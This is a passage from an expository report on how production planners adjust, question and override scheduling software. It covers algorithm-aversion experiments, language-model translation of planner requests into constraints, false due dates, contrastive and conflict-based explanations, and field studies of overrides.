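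Participants in these missions had seconds to react and no changeovers or customers to consider, and only one person in the larger experiment had military experience. The results are therefore weak evidence about experienced planners, but they suggest that an interface should let people combine goals, and that people's confidence in their adjustments is a poor measure of how well the adjustments work.

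In larger forecasting experiments, people were much more willing to use an algorithm when they had some control over its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants could use a statistical model whose predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

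The second study, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model. Of those who could not adjust it, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust it by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively. People therefore cared about having some control, but hardly about how much. In both studies, those who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately on average, because more of them used it.

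In the third study, 818 people made a round of forecasts, saw their results and then chose a method for a second round:

| Method in the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecast | 24.50 |

The first two rows did not differ significantly, so small adjustments did little harm but brought no measurable improvement. People chose their own method, so part of the gap between the other rows may reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

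People's willingness to use a system doesn't show that it improves their decisions. Accuracy rose in these studies because the model forecast better than the participants did. If a scheduling system is worse than the planner at some task, the same willingness will make the plant's results worse. Dietvorst and colleagues note that tight limits may not help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks, as planners often do. For example, a planner who may move a due date by only ten minutes can't enter what they learned from the phone call about A2.

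The second study also points to a risk in how companies introduce software. If a nearly powerless control leads to as much acceptance as a useful one, a vendor can win planners over with a slider that never changes the schedule. A plant can test for this by moving each control across its whole range on past data and counting how often the sequence changes.

### Turning a spoken request into a constraint

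Many planners would rather say "B1 has to be finished by hour 8" than search for the right field. A language model can translate such a request, but the system must first determine which of the four kinds of adjustment it is. One system that shows how the translation can work is *MAPLE*, which Chen, Hu and Luo (2026) tested on scheduling, staff rostering, vehicle routing and other planning problems.

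The language model first identifies which data or part of the optimisation program the request affects. If the request refers to an earlier decision, such as keeping an order on its machine, the software looks up that decision in the accepted plan. The model then rewrites only the affected part. The software checks that the program runs on a small example, and if it fails, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it. A conventional search then computes the plan. If the output fails the final checks, the software rejects the change and keeps the previous version.

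*MAPLE* completed all 15 test sequences, each with 12 successive changes. On problems with a single objective, its plans scored an average of 0.951, where 1 matches the reference solutions. The strongest comparison system delivered accepted, feasible plans for only 51% of the stages, but after one rejected answer it scored zero for the rest of the sequence, and several rejections were for a missing text field. *MAPLE*'s developers also designed the test. When goals compete, *MAPLE* stores a set of non-dominated plans, but it uses the first one in the set when a later request refers to "the earlier plan". In a factory, a scheduling system should use the plan that the planner released.

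Getting a language model to write a whole scheduling model is harder. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tested this on six problems, including a bottling line and an injection-moulding plant. With one direct request, 14.8% of the programs ran and reached the reference result. When several language-model agents divided the work and could look up the solver's documentation, 59.3% did, and 80.6% did on the four simpler problems. Most failures on those four were coding errors, and the formulation was nearly always right. The language models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better.

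An optimisation model that runs may still describe the wrong problem. In *EvoOpt-LLM*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 7 billion parameters to write optimisation models from descriptions. Its models ran in 65.9% of cases but had the right meaning in only 26.4%, so at most about 40% of those that ran were correct. To change an existing model, their system adds variables and constraints, such as a limit on available workers, and leaves the objective function unchanged. This prevents a request about overtime from accidentally changing customer priorities, although the new constraint could still be wrong.

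Results for small changes are better but rest on few cases. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a system for a modular production plant. A user approves every change the system makes to the model. The system handled all five test cases that required such changes, and proposed a concrete repair in three of four cases where no valid plan existed. Grumbach and Görlitz's 24 sessions, described earlier, had no failures. But a system that got one request in ten wrong would pass 24 independent tests about 8% of the time, and those 24 sessions repeated only eight requests. None of these figures gives a reliable error rate for a shop floor, where people also mumble, abbreviate and talk over machine noise.

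*VeriSimpl* (2026) points out that a wrong formulation can look almost identical to the right one. The request about B1 needs the constraint "end of B1 ≤ 8", but the language model might write "start of B1 ≤ 8". The original sequence starts B1 at hour 6, so it satisfies the wrong constraint and remains the cheapest. The solver returns the same schedule without an error, and B1 finishes at hour 10, after the lorry has left.

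Before the system re-solves the schedule, it should show the planner the stored constraint in plain words, such as "B1 must finish by hour 8, hard, today only". *SAC-Opt* (2025) uses a language model to translate coded constraints back into ordinary language. Its prompt also contains the original problem description, so the model may repeat what the user wanted instead of describing the code. For common constraints, a fixed template that fills in the stored order, time and status is safer.

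The planner can also test the constraint on two schedules she already understands. A1-A2-B1-B2 should now fail because it finishes B1 at hour 10, though the constraint on B1's start would wrongly accept it. A1-B1-B2-A2 should pass. If the language model had applied the deadline to every B order, this schedule would wrongly fail because B2 finishes at hour 10. The check takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the code. *VeriSimpl* develops a related idea for software, using the solver to construct simplified diagnostic questions about the problem.

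After these checks, the system can re-solve without releasing the result and show what changed in the schedule. *OptiChat* (2025) supports such trials. When a user doubts a solution and suggests a counterexample, the software adds it as a constraint and solves again. A planner who asks why B1 doesn't follow A1 would learn that this order would raise the cost from 6 to 8, and could decide whether to keep the constraint.

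### False due dates and padded times

Operators who can't get the schedule they want through the intended controls may enter false data. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment, one participant who could combine goals complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." One comment doesn't show how common this is, but factory operators would clearly be tempted to do it.

Suppose the planner wants B1 earlier and enters a due date of hour 6 instead of 8. Under an earliest-due-date rule, a sufficiently early false date moves B1 to the front. Under the objective function in the four-order example, the false date doesn't change the sequence. It adds two hours of lateness to B1 in both A1-A2-B1-B2 and A1-B1-B2-A2, so the first sequence's objective value stays 2 lower, and no other sequence has a lower value. A planner who learned to enter false dates on an older system might try an even earlier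 one, which would also fail.

Falsifying another order's date does work. If she enters hour 12 for A2, though its customer hasn't agreed to the change, A1-B1-B2-A2 has a cost of 5, lower than the original's 6. A2 then finishes at hour 13. The system reports it as one hour late, but the customer has waited four hours. Anyone who uses the false date to plan transport or answer the customer's call also gets the wrong information.

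Padded times cause harm more slowly. Suppose someone enters 5 hours for B1, which really takes 4, to allow for delays. The sequence stays the same, but the schedule now ends B1 at hour 11 and B2 at hour 13. If B1 runs normally, the line is free at hour 10. A crew that still waits until hour 11 to start B2 delivers it an hour late, when starting at hour 10 would have finished it on time.

Each trick leaves traces. False due dates differ from the dates in order confirmations, and people often enter them just before a re-solve and restore the original dates afterwards. The screen shows orders with falsely early dates as late, but once finished they wait in the warehouse for collection. Padded operations regularly finish ahead of their entered times. Crews can hide this sign by slowing down to fill the time, so engineers should also compare the entries with times recorded before anyone changed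 them.

If a plant only punishes false entries, planners will probably hide them better. Some padding is also reasonable, because processing times vary and a schedule based on averages will often run late. The plant can let planners add padding openly, by recording a buffer separately from the measured time and an internal target date separately from the promised one. The scheduling system can use the buffer and the internal date, while the original data stays intact for everyone else. If planners still falsify dates after that, the scheduling system's weights probably don't reflect the plant's goals.

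## Showing operators what they need to judge a schedule

When a planner opens a new schedule, she usually sees a Gantt chart, with a row for each machine and a bar showing when each job will run. The chart doesn't show that job A2 was near the front of the queue until the last re-solve, or that the whole sequence depends on a due date nobody has confirmed since Monday. Before she releases the schedule, she needs to know what changed and why, what the change makes worse, what would happen without it, and what the scheduling system assumed.

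Suppose a re-solve replaces A1-A2-B1-B2 with A1-B1-B2-A2 after someone raised B1's weight from 2 to 4. The screen could answer her questions like this:

| Question | On the chart | Beside the chart |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | an outline at each order's old position | the moved orders, with A2 at the top because only A2 finishes later |
| Why? | a mark on B1 | "B1's weight: 2 to 4, entered by sales at 8:10" |
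| What does it cost? | the hours late on each late order | lateness by order and number of changeovers, before and after |
| What did the system assume? | a different shade for jobs with doubtful data | each doubtful value, its source and when someone last confirmed it |
| What would happen otherwise? | the old sequence in a second row | finish times and costs of both schedules, on the same data |

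With B1's new weight, the old schedule has a cost of 10 and the new one has a cost of 8, so the re-solve improved the schedule. The system has to recalculate the old schedule's cost before it shows the comparison. Otherwise the planner, who last saw a cost of 6, would see it rise to 8, and the re-solve would seem to have made things worse.

If several inputs changed between two runs, the system can find which one changed the schedule by undoing them one at a time. Suppose B1's weight rose to 4 and changeovers lengthened to 2 hours. The solver still returns A1-B1-B2-A2 with the old changeover time but goes back to A1-A2-B1-B2 with the old weight, so the weight caused the switch.

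### Why is B1 late?

A planner who asks this about the original schedule probably wants to know why B1 isn't on time. A contrastive explanation answers by comparing the schedule with the best one that gives her what she had in mind:

1. The system turns the question into a constraint, here "B1 must finish by hour 8".
2. It adds this constraint and leaves the data, the other constraints and all locks as they are.
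3. It re-solves without releasing the result.
4. It compares the costs of the two schedules term by term.

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) gives templates for the first step. The template for "Why is this job here?" forbids the current assignment, the one for "Why isn't it there?" requires the missing assignment, and the one for "Why this job instead of that one?" does both. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) uses the same approach for questions such as why an activity doesn't finish before a certain time.

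With B1's original weight of 2, the solver returns A1-B1-B2-A2, and the comparison is:

| Cost of | Current schedule | B1 on time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1's lateness | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| A2's lateness | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Changeovers | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | +2 |

The screen can show this in two sentences: "B1 could finish on time, but A2 would then be four hours late and the line would need a second changeover. The cost would rise by 2." A planner who has just heard from A2's customer will see that this answer depends on the wrong due date for A2, hour 9, and will know to correct that entry.

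In a larger schedule, the list of differences can get long. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) uses meeting schedules to illustrate a way to shorten it. The explanation lists only enough penalty scores to prove that the alternative is worse. For example, if lower is better and the proposed schedule scores 10, it is enough to show that two people's ratings for a noon meeting already add up to 11.

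The comparison proves that the current schedule is better only if the solver has searched far enough. If it stops at a time limit, it may not have found the best alternative. Many solvers also report a lower bound, a cost that no valid schedule can go below. If the bound for schedules with B1 on time is 7, the current schedule at 6 is better, even if the solver hasn't found the best alternative yet. If the bound is 5, a better alternative may still exist, and the screen should show that. Sometimes the alternative has a lower cost than the current schedule, which means the original search missed it. The system should then offer it to the planner.

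The planner still has to judge the weights herself, and decide whether four hours of A2's time are really worth two of B1's.

### When no schedule meets the request

Step 3 sometimes finds no valid schedule, for instance if the planner asks for all four orders on time. The system should then show her which due dates conflict, as described earlier. To find them, it can look for a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one were removed. In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) describes a simple way to find one, developed for scheduling satellite images. The system removes constraints one at a time, checking after each removal whether a valid schedule exists. If one does, the constraint just removed is part of the conflict, and the system puts it back. Otherwise, the constraint stays out.

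| Due date removed | Is there a valid schedule? | Part of the conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| A1, hour 4 | yes, A2-B1-B2-A1 | yes |
| A2, hour 9 | yes, A1-B1-B2-A2 | yes |
| B1, hour 8 | yes, A1-A2-B1-B2 | yes |
| B2, hour 12 | no | no |

The planner learns that asking B2's customer for more time would be pointless. The changeover hour is also part of the conflict, because without it A1, B1 and A2 could finish at hours 3, 7 and 9. But cutting the changeover to half an hour wouldn't help, since A2 would still finish at hour 10. A minimal conflict identifies the constraints involved but not how much any of them has to change. To find that out, Khan proposes a second calculation that searches for the cheapest sufficient change among those an operator can make, then re-solves the full problem to check it.

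Fixing one conflict may reveal another. Lera-Leri and colleagues note that a large problem can contain a huge number of minimal conflicts, and that commercial solvers quickly return one of them, which may not be the smallest. The system should therefore re-solve the schedule after each correction, before the planner promises anything to a customer.

Khan compared this method with a program that inspected the finished schedule without using the solver, as many explanation tools do. The test had three satellites and ten image requests, seven of which were impossible to schedule. For two of the seven, the program reported a cause that wasn't part of the conflict. For three others, the conflict had two causes and the program found only one. Khan warns that incomplete diagnoses lead to corrections that have no effect, but in these three cases removing either cause would have been enough, so the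 operator would have missed one of two possible remedies. In a factory, B1 might be able to run on either line 2 or line 3, but line 2 lacks a tool and line 3 has no time left in the shift. A planner who hears only about the tool may buy one when an hour of overtime would have been cheaper.

Khan designed this single artificial case to expose such errors, and no satellite operators took part. The method is also slow on large problems. It explained every impossible request in under 15 seconds for typical batches of 25 to 50 requests, but took 14 minutes for 200. In a plant that re-solves every five minutes, the system would have to explain a particular order only when the planner asks about it.

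Lera-Leri and colleagues also use minimal conflicts when a request is possible but would make the schedule worse. They add the condition that the new schedule must cost no more than the current one, which makes every worse request infeasible. For "B1 by hour 8" with a cost of at most 6, the conflict contains the charges for A1's and A2's lateness and for changeovers, and the requirement to run B2, but not the charge for B2's lateness. They deliberately leave out the size of the cost difference because they consider numerical comparisons undesirable in explanations. This seems wrong for a planner, who would probably accept an extra cost of 2 to keep a customer happy, but not an extra cost of 200.

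A conflict can be hard to read even when it is minimal. In one example, a student asks why a degree plan doesn't put a programming course in semester 4, and the conflict has eight constraints besides the request. They make sense only in the right order. Two follow-up courses require the programming course and run only in spring, so the student could take one in semester 6 at the earliest. A compulsory autumn course requires one of those two, so it would have to come after semester 6, when the degree ends. The method links constraints that share a decision and gives the resulting network to a language model, which puts it into words. On degree plans and project schedules, the explanations contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than those the model wrote without the network. This comparison covers only the quality of the text, so it doesn't show whether a planner would catch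 more bad schedules.

### Scores for each factor

Many explanation tools for machine learning produce attribution scores, which divide an outcome among the factors behind it. The best-known method is SHAP. To apply it to a scheduling system, engineers would collect the inputs and results of many past or simulated runs and train a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the result from the inputs. SHAP would then calculate how much each input moves the surrogate's prediction away from a reference value, averaged over every order in which the inputs could change.

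The four-order line shows how such scores can mislead. In the reference case, B1 has weight 4, A2 is due at hour 13, and B1 is on time. In the actual case, B1 has weight 2, A2 is due at hour 9, and B1 is two hours late. Changing only the weight or only the date from its reference value doesn't make B1 late, so whichever changes second adds the full two hours. Averaged over both sequences, each input adds one hour, so the screen would show "B1's weight: +1 hour, A2's due date: +1 hour". A planner would reasonably conclude that correcting A2's date saves one hour, but it saves two.

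These scores come from exact results, and a surrogate introduces errors of its own. A surrogate that only sums the effects of the two inputs, fitted to the four combinations of weight and date, would predict that B1 is 1.5 hours late. Attribution scores can help engineers find which inputs generally matter across thousands of runs. They can't prove that a request is impossible or show what a particular change would do, so they are a poor basis for approving a single schedule.

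### Explanations built from arguments

*Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) is an early formal proposal for explaining schedules. It treats each possible assignment, such as "job 2 on machine 1", as an argument. Two arguments attack each other if they put the same job on different machines. A valid schedule is a set of arguments that contains no attacks and attacks every argument outside it. If a planner's own schedule fails this test, the attack or missing attack shows why, and a template turns it into a sentence such as "two machines have the same job" or "nobody has scheduled job 2". The planner can also enter fixed decisions, such as a nurse being off sick, and the system flags any assignment that breaks them.

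The method judges a schedule by checking whether moving one job or swapping two would finish all the work sooner. These checks are quick, but a schedule can pass both without being the best. Suppose one machine has two four-hour jobs and another has six one-hour jobs. No single move or swap shortens the eight hours, yet the work would take only seven if each machine had one long job and three short ones. The method can therefore prove that a schedule can be improved, but not that it is optimal. It also ignores the order of jobs on a machine, so it wouldn't help with the four-order line. Čyras and colleagues didn't test the method with users.

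Two of them later worked on such a test. In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) extended the method to travel distances, skills and shared equipment, and tried it with 28 employees of Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities. The participants repaired faulty schedules, half of them by hand and half with a tool that suggested improvements and gave reasons. They answered 54% of the questions correctly by hand and 74% with the tool, and the median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

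The study compared using the tool with having no tool, so the gain may come entirely from the suggestions rather than the explanations. The tool's own checks also determined which schedules counted as correct, which favours people who used it. The study is still better evidence than most explanation methods have, because people in the industry worked with the explanations.

### What eleven planners asked for

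In *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) asked planners what they need from explanations, which researchers who design explanations usually decide for themselves. The eleven participants were the entire planning team for the German plants of a large multinational manufacturer. A simple search program currently proposes the order of jobs for the next day to enter the frozen zone, which covers three to ten days depending on the plant. The planners correct these proposals by hand every day, and they also repair the schedule by hand when a delivery won't arrive in time for a job inside the frozen zone.

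The company plans to replace the program, and the survey was meant to find out what the new system should explain. The planners answered 31 questions on paper, some about repairs after a missed delivery and some about the daily schedule.

| Question | Answers from the 11 planners |
|---|---|
| Would you trust a repaired schedule without further information? | 6 would not |
| Would you trust the daily schedule without further information? | 8 would not |
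| Which form should explanations take? (several answers allowed) | tables 8, bullet points 5, graphs 2 |
| What should the explanation of a schedule cover? (several answers allowed) | reasons to accept a broken constraint 8, constraints 5, assumptions 4 |
| Which schedules should the system show if several are valid? (several answers allowed) | the best three 7, a mix of product types 3, only the best 2, all of them 2 |
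| How long should information about the search be? | a tooltip 9, half a page 2 |

All eleven planners expected AI to help with at least some planning tasks. For repairs, they agreed that they didn't need to follow every step of the algorithm. Good ratings on the relevant measures would be enough, as long as the system described the schedule and gave a reason for the ratings. Even if the system had done well at repairs in the past, one planner would not trust it, three wanted it to keep describing its schedules, and the other seven also wanted to know how it had found them.

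They were particularly interested in whether the search had finished. Two always wanted to know when the program had found its best schedule, and eight wanted at least a warning if it found that schedule near the end of the computing time, so that they could let it run longer. Eight also asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, which is hard to fit into a tooltip. Perhaps they wanted to read about the method once and see only a line or two each day.

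Heider and colleagues decided against SHAP-style scores because they had no suitable surrogate model and pilot tests suggested that the planners would need extensive training to interpret the scores. Data scientists on the project filled in the questionnaire as they thought the planners would, and they predicted the answers well. They themselves would have preferred statistical assurances, which the planners had no experience in reading.

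Eleven people from one company can't represent planners in general, and Heider and colleagues don't claim that they do. To keep the session within 45 minutes, they left out repeated questions that would have checked whether answers were consistent. Researchers from the company were in the room, although managers never saw the individual forms. Five of the planners expected AI to threaten their own jobs sooner or later, which may have affected what they wanted from it.

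The larger problem is that the planners described what they wanted before they had used the new system. Only four of the eleven wanted the explanation of a schedule to include assumptions, and six wanted them in the explanation of how the system found the schedule. Yet planners are the people best placed to catch a false assumption. The survey is therefore better evidence of what planners will read than of what would help them find a bad schedule. Heider and colleagues point out that only trials with real displays can show what would help.

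### Convincing explanations of wrong schedules

Explanations may make planners worse at judging schedules, even when planners want them. Green's review of public-sector algorithms, discussed earlier, found that explanations often raise people's trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. The same problem may have occurred in Leigh and colleagues' study. For one question, the tool recommended a schedule that wasn't the best, and every respondent gave an answer that met the tool's standard. This is consistent with people following the tool, but one question is weak evidence, and nobody saw the recommendation without the reasons.

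In another question, a job needed two instruments held by different workers. The tool kept suggesting moving the job from one worker to the other, but the solution was to move an instrument. Only 29% of respondents gave a correct schedule, the worst result in the study. An explanation can distract people from the right remedy by directing their attention to the ones the software can suggest.

Explanations taken directly from the solver can also mislead planners. Khan's explanations passed every accuracy test, but the tests measured agreement with the scheduling model. If A2's due date is wrong in the database, the answer to "why is B1 late?" is also wrong, even though its figures add up. That answer may convince a planner who would have been suspicious of a chart with no explanation.

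The most promising reply is to choose explanations that are easy to check. The planner can't search through millions of sequences to find the best schedule, but she can often check a single claim about a schedule quickly. For example, she can look up A2's due date in the order confirmation within a minute. An explanation helps her find errors if it consists of claims like this, which she can compare with something outside the scheduling system, such as a document, a shelf or a machine. An attribution score gives her nothing to compare. Heider and colleagues add that checking an explanation should take much less time than doing the task by hand. Without explanations, their planners expected to recheck every schedule or ignore it.

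A plant can test whether easy checks make planners less likely to accept a wrong schedule. It could put a false due date into some trial schedules, show half the planners the contrastive answer and the other half only the chart, and count how many in each group notice the error.

In a forecasting experiment that Azani and colleagues describe, detailed information also helped people learn how to make the decision, whereas direct suggestions led to better decisions at the time. A plant might therefore give new planners fuller explanations than it gives experienced ones in the middle of a shift.

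### Old data, uncertain times and how much to show

Most screens show when the system last re-solved, which can be misleading. A schedule computed at 10:05 may depend on a stock count from 7:00 and a due date from last week. The planner needs to know the age of the data, but a list of every value and its age would be too long to read. The system can shorten the list by working out how much each value would have to change to alter the schedule. A1-A2-B1-B2 remains the best sequence as long as A2 is due by hour 11, so the screen could show "A2 due at hour 9, last confirmed Monday. If it is due after hour 11, B1 should run before it." Moving B2's due date later would never change the sequence, so the screen can leave that out.

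The same thresholds can determine when to alert the planner. Azani and colleagues warn that very frequent updates distract people from important details. They cite an experiment on supplier lead times in which constant updating led to a cycle of interventions, overproduction and excess stock. The system can take in new data every five minutes but alert the planner only when a value approaches the point at which the schedule would change.

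A chart also makes processing times look more certain than they are. In the earlier lorry example, the planner moved B1 forward so that it would finish at hour 8, exactly when the lorry leaves. If A1 takes between 2.75 and 3.5 hours and B1 between 3.75 and 4.5, B1 will finish between hours 7.5 and 9, but its bar ends at hour 8 and looks safe. A better display would show the whole range and mark the lorry's departure within it.

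In the bachelor's thesis *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories*, Hedea (2025) simulated how schedules built on fixed times perform when the times vary. On a standard test problem with tight deadlines, nearly all runs missed a deadline. A moderate reward to the solver for finishing jobs early cut the share of such runs to between 20% and 30% and made the schedule at most 5% longer. The thesis also describes a check that guarantees every deadline is met as long as each job stays within its range. For B1, the guarantee would require a lorry that leaves at hour 9 or later.

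Showing uncertainty may make planners less willing to accept schedules. Azani and colleagues cite a study in which people who could see how uncertain forecasts were felt less inclined to follow them and thought them less valuable. That reaction would be right for B1, because the planner should doubt that it will catch the lorry. But if every bar on the chart has a blurred end, she may come to distrust them all equally. The screen could show ranges only for orders that might miss a promised time.

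Summary figures save time but can hide who has to wait. The schedules A1-A2-B1-B2 and A1-B1-B2-A2 both have a weighted lateness of 4, but B1 is late in the first and A2 is late in the second. A planner who saw only the total would think nothing had changed for customers. It is safer to group details that she would deal with in the same way. Khan's system, for example, combines storage limits at successive times into a single storage problem and gives every constraint a label that operators understand.

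Too much detail may also harm judgement. In forecasting research that Azani and colleagues review, people interpreted nine data points less consistently than one and made worse forecasts from the nine. Graphs worked better than tables when figures had a steady trend, and tables worked better otherwise. Order dates and machine times seldom follow a trend, which fits Heider's planners' preference for tables. One of those planners also suggested recording the full explanation in a log instead of displaying it, so that people could look it up if something went wrong.

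## Judging when an override improves the result

A planner who understands a schedule and can change it still has to decide whether she should. In the lorry example, finishing B1 by hour 8 raises the calculated cost, so the override is worthwhile only if the claim about the lorry is likely enough to be true, and missing the lorry would be expensive enough, to justify the increase.

### The break-even rule

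Let q be the probability that the claim about the lorry is true. Let K be the cost of missing the lorry, on top of the lateness that the objective function already counts. The planner has three choices:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep A1-A2-B1-B2 | 6 + qK |
| Add the deadline and re-solve: A1-B1-B2-A2 | 8 |
| Drag B1 forward by hand: A1-B1-A2-B2 | 10 |

The re-solved override is worthwhile when qK is more than 2, and the hand-dragged one when qK is more than 4. If K is 10, the claim must be more than 20% likely to be true to justify re-solving, and more than 40% likely to justify dragging. A planner who is 30% sure should therefore override the schedule if her software can re-solve around the deadline, and leave the schedule alone if it can't. If K is 3, she must be more than 67% sure to justify re-solving, and dragging isn't worthwhile even if she is certain.

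K is often easier to estimate than q because K can't exceed the price of a substitute. If a courier could deliver B1 on time for the equivalent of 3, missing the lorry costs at most 3.

The rule assumes that the override will work, but because processing times are uncertain, as described earlier, B1 may still miss the lorry. If the override gives B1 only an even chance of catching the lorry, it saves half as much on average, and with K = 10 the threshold for re-solving rises from 20% to 40%.

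The planner can also phone the haulier to check the claim first. Suppose she is 30% sure it is true. If she re-solves without calling, the cost is 8. If she calls, there is a 30% chance that the claim is true and she re-solves at a cost of 8, and a 70% chance that it is false and she keeps the original schedule at a cost of 6. The average is 6.6, so the call saves 1.4. If she were already 90% sure, it would save only 0.2. A call saves the most near the break-even point of 20%, where it saves 1.6. She has to call before hour 3, when the line starts the next order.

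A single result is a poor guide to whether an override was right. If a planner overrides the schedule on ten claims and three are true, the overrides might cost 20 in total and save 30. The plant gains 10, even though seven of the overrides were unnecessary. A manager who criticised the planner for those seven would discourage a practice that is profitable overall.

A planner's change can't improve the schedule if the solver has completed its search, the weights reflect the plant's priorities, and the planner has no information that the system lacks.

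### Planners who set the system's advice aside

Researchers have seldom measured what overrides do in factories. Azani and colleagues searched for work published since 2000 and found 59,404 publications on production planning, of which 856 discussed the role of people. After screening these and following up citations, they kept 24 on how people and planning systems interact. Only seven of those focused on job-shop scheduling.

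The most direct evidence concerns material planning, one level above the job schedule. Fransoo and Wiers (2008), in *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, compared planners' decisions with the system's proposals. They chose a setting where the system's model represented reality adequately, so a poor model would not readily explain why planners departed from the proposals. The planners still disregarded most of the system's recommendations, and they disregarded more of them when the planning problem was more complex.

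That result has two possible explanations. A complex problem has more details that nobody has entered, so planners may have known more than the system. It is also harder to follow, so they may have fallen back on simpler methods. Comparing planners' decisions with the system's proposals can't settle this, because it measures how much they differ, not which was right. According to Azani and colleagues, Fransoo and Wiers attribute most adjustments to information missing from the planning system, and think planners could change parameters instead of final plans if they received the necessary feedback. Another study in the same review found that overconfidence affects planners' decisions when their intuition conflicts with the system's solution. Missing information and overconfidence could both lead to overrides in the same plant.

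Judging by an online experiment, reluctance to be corrected seems a less likely cause. In *Do people willfully ignore decision support?*, Momsen, Bachler and colleagues gave participants ten customer orders, each with a quantity, a revenue and a penalty for rejecting it, and asked them to choose which to run on a machine with capacity for 100 units. With one click, participants could open a free decision aid that recommended the best possible selection, worth €5.60. They had no information beyond what the aid used, so departing from its recommendation could only cost them money.

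Of the 203 people who could open the aid from the start, 73% did so for their first decision. Another 218 had to choose unaided before they could open it and revise their choice, and 85% of them opened it even though it might show that they had been wrong. On their first decision, the group with the aid earned about €4.44 on average, including those who never opened it, compared with €3.09 for the group without it. Those who opened it at once averaged €4.99, so some of them still did not choose the best answer.

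In a second experiment, the choice of orders also affected another participant's pay. Some people could open an aid that maximised their own earnings at the other person's expense, and 44 of 119 left it closed. Those who opened it earned €4.19 on average and the other participant received €0.99, compared with €2.31 and €1.94 when it stayed closed. Momsen and colleagues suggest that people may avoid such advice so that it doesn't tempt them. In a factory, a planner might likewise ignore a schedule because she dislikes whom it favours, in which case more accurate calculations wouldn't change her mind.

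Around nine in ten of these participants were students, and they solved a one-off puzzle with complete data. Experienced planners rarely have complete data, and they have usually seen the software fail. The experiment shows that people will look at good advice when it is free and they have no reason to doubt it, but those conditions are much easier than the ones planners face on a shop floor.

Spiliotopoulou, van Jaarsveld and Tan, in *Trust in AI Recommendations in Supply Chain Planning*, used a more complicated task, a game in which 150 students bought components and assembled phones and computers over several rounds. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposed plans to 116 of them in at least one game. These students changed 50.3% of the plans, but only 14.3% of the individual decisions in them. A plant that counted changed schedules would therefore report a much higher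 override rate than one that counted changed jobs, for the same behaviour.

Larger departures from the proposed plan were associated with lower scores. This correlation may overstate the harm from overrides, because a difficult round could both lower the score and prompt more changes, and the preliminary analysis did not adjust for luck in demand. Access to the network raised the average total in the second game from 24.8 to 26.2. By the third game, people without it had caught up, averaging 25.5 compared with 25.6 for those with it. This suggests that such a tool helps most when planners are new to the task, although three games are very little practice compared with what factory planners get.

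IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* describes how constant intervention failed at Oerlikon Contraves, a Swiss defence supplier. Its planners kept rescheduling open orders and updating lead times to improve deliveries, but order fulfilment stayed low. Each change could make sense for one order and still upset the plan for the others. Delivery recovered after the company introduced new planning software and moved the decisions into one department, but because it did both, it is unclear which helped.

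### Better information or an awkward instruction

Operators on the floor depart from instructions for more than one reason, and a plant should respond to each differently. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packers in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where software told them which items to pack in which box and in what sequence. The packers deviated on 5.8% of packages, and this slowed packing on average.

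Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the worker uses information the algorithm lacks to find a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction precisely, for example because the items fit the prescribed box only in one awkward arrangement. The same override can be either kind. An operator who runs B1 before A2 may know that A2's material is damp, or may want to avoid a difficult setup. The plant should correct the data in the first case and, in the second, check whether the crew can reliably do what the schedule requires.

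The researchers then trained a model to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Packers could still override the new instructions. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the targeted packages, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The equivalent in a factory would be to find the sequences that crews keep rearranging and include the real difficulty in the model. If every shift takes an extra half hour over a certain changeover, the system should plan for that half hour. However, a plant could also end up planning around a bad habit. Packing time is easy to measure, but a sequence that suits the crew may delay a customer two days later. The plant should account for such delays before it changes the model.

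Workers may also be reacting to a fault in the algorithm. Shopifreaks' newsletter item *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* describes managers' complaints that a staffing system overreacted to a brief slowdown in packages and recommended cuts that didn't match conditions on the floor. These complaints aren't measured outcomes, but they illustrate how software can mistake noise for a trend too.

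### Changing the answer or changing the inputs

The results of two field experiments at spare-parts retailers seem to conflict on whether people should intervene at all. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found that overrides significantly reduced profits. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a later paper in *Management Science*, found that human adjustments raised them.

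| | Kesavan and Kushwaha | *Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* |
|---|---|---|
| Business | automobile spare-parts retailer | spare-parts retail chain |
| What merchants could change | the tool's decisions | the demand forecast fed into an inventory algorithm |
| Compared with | the tool's own decisions | automation without human intervention |
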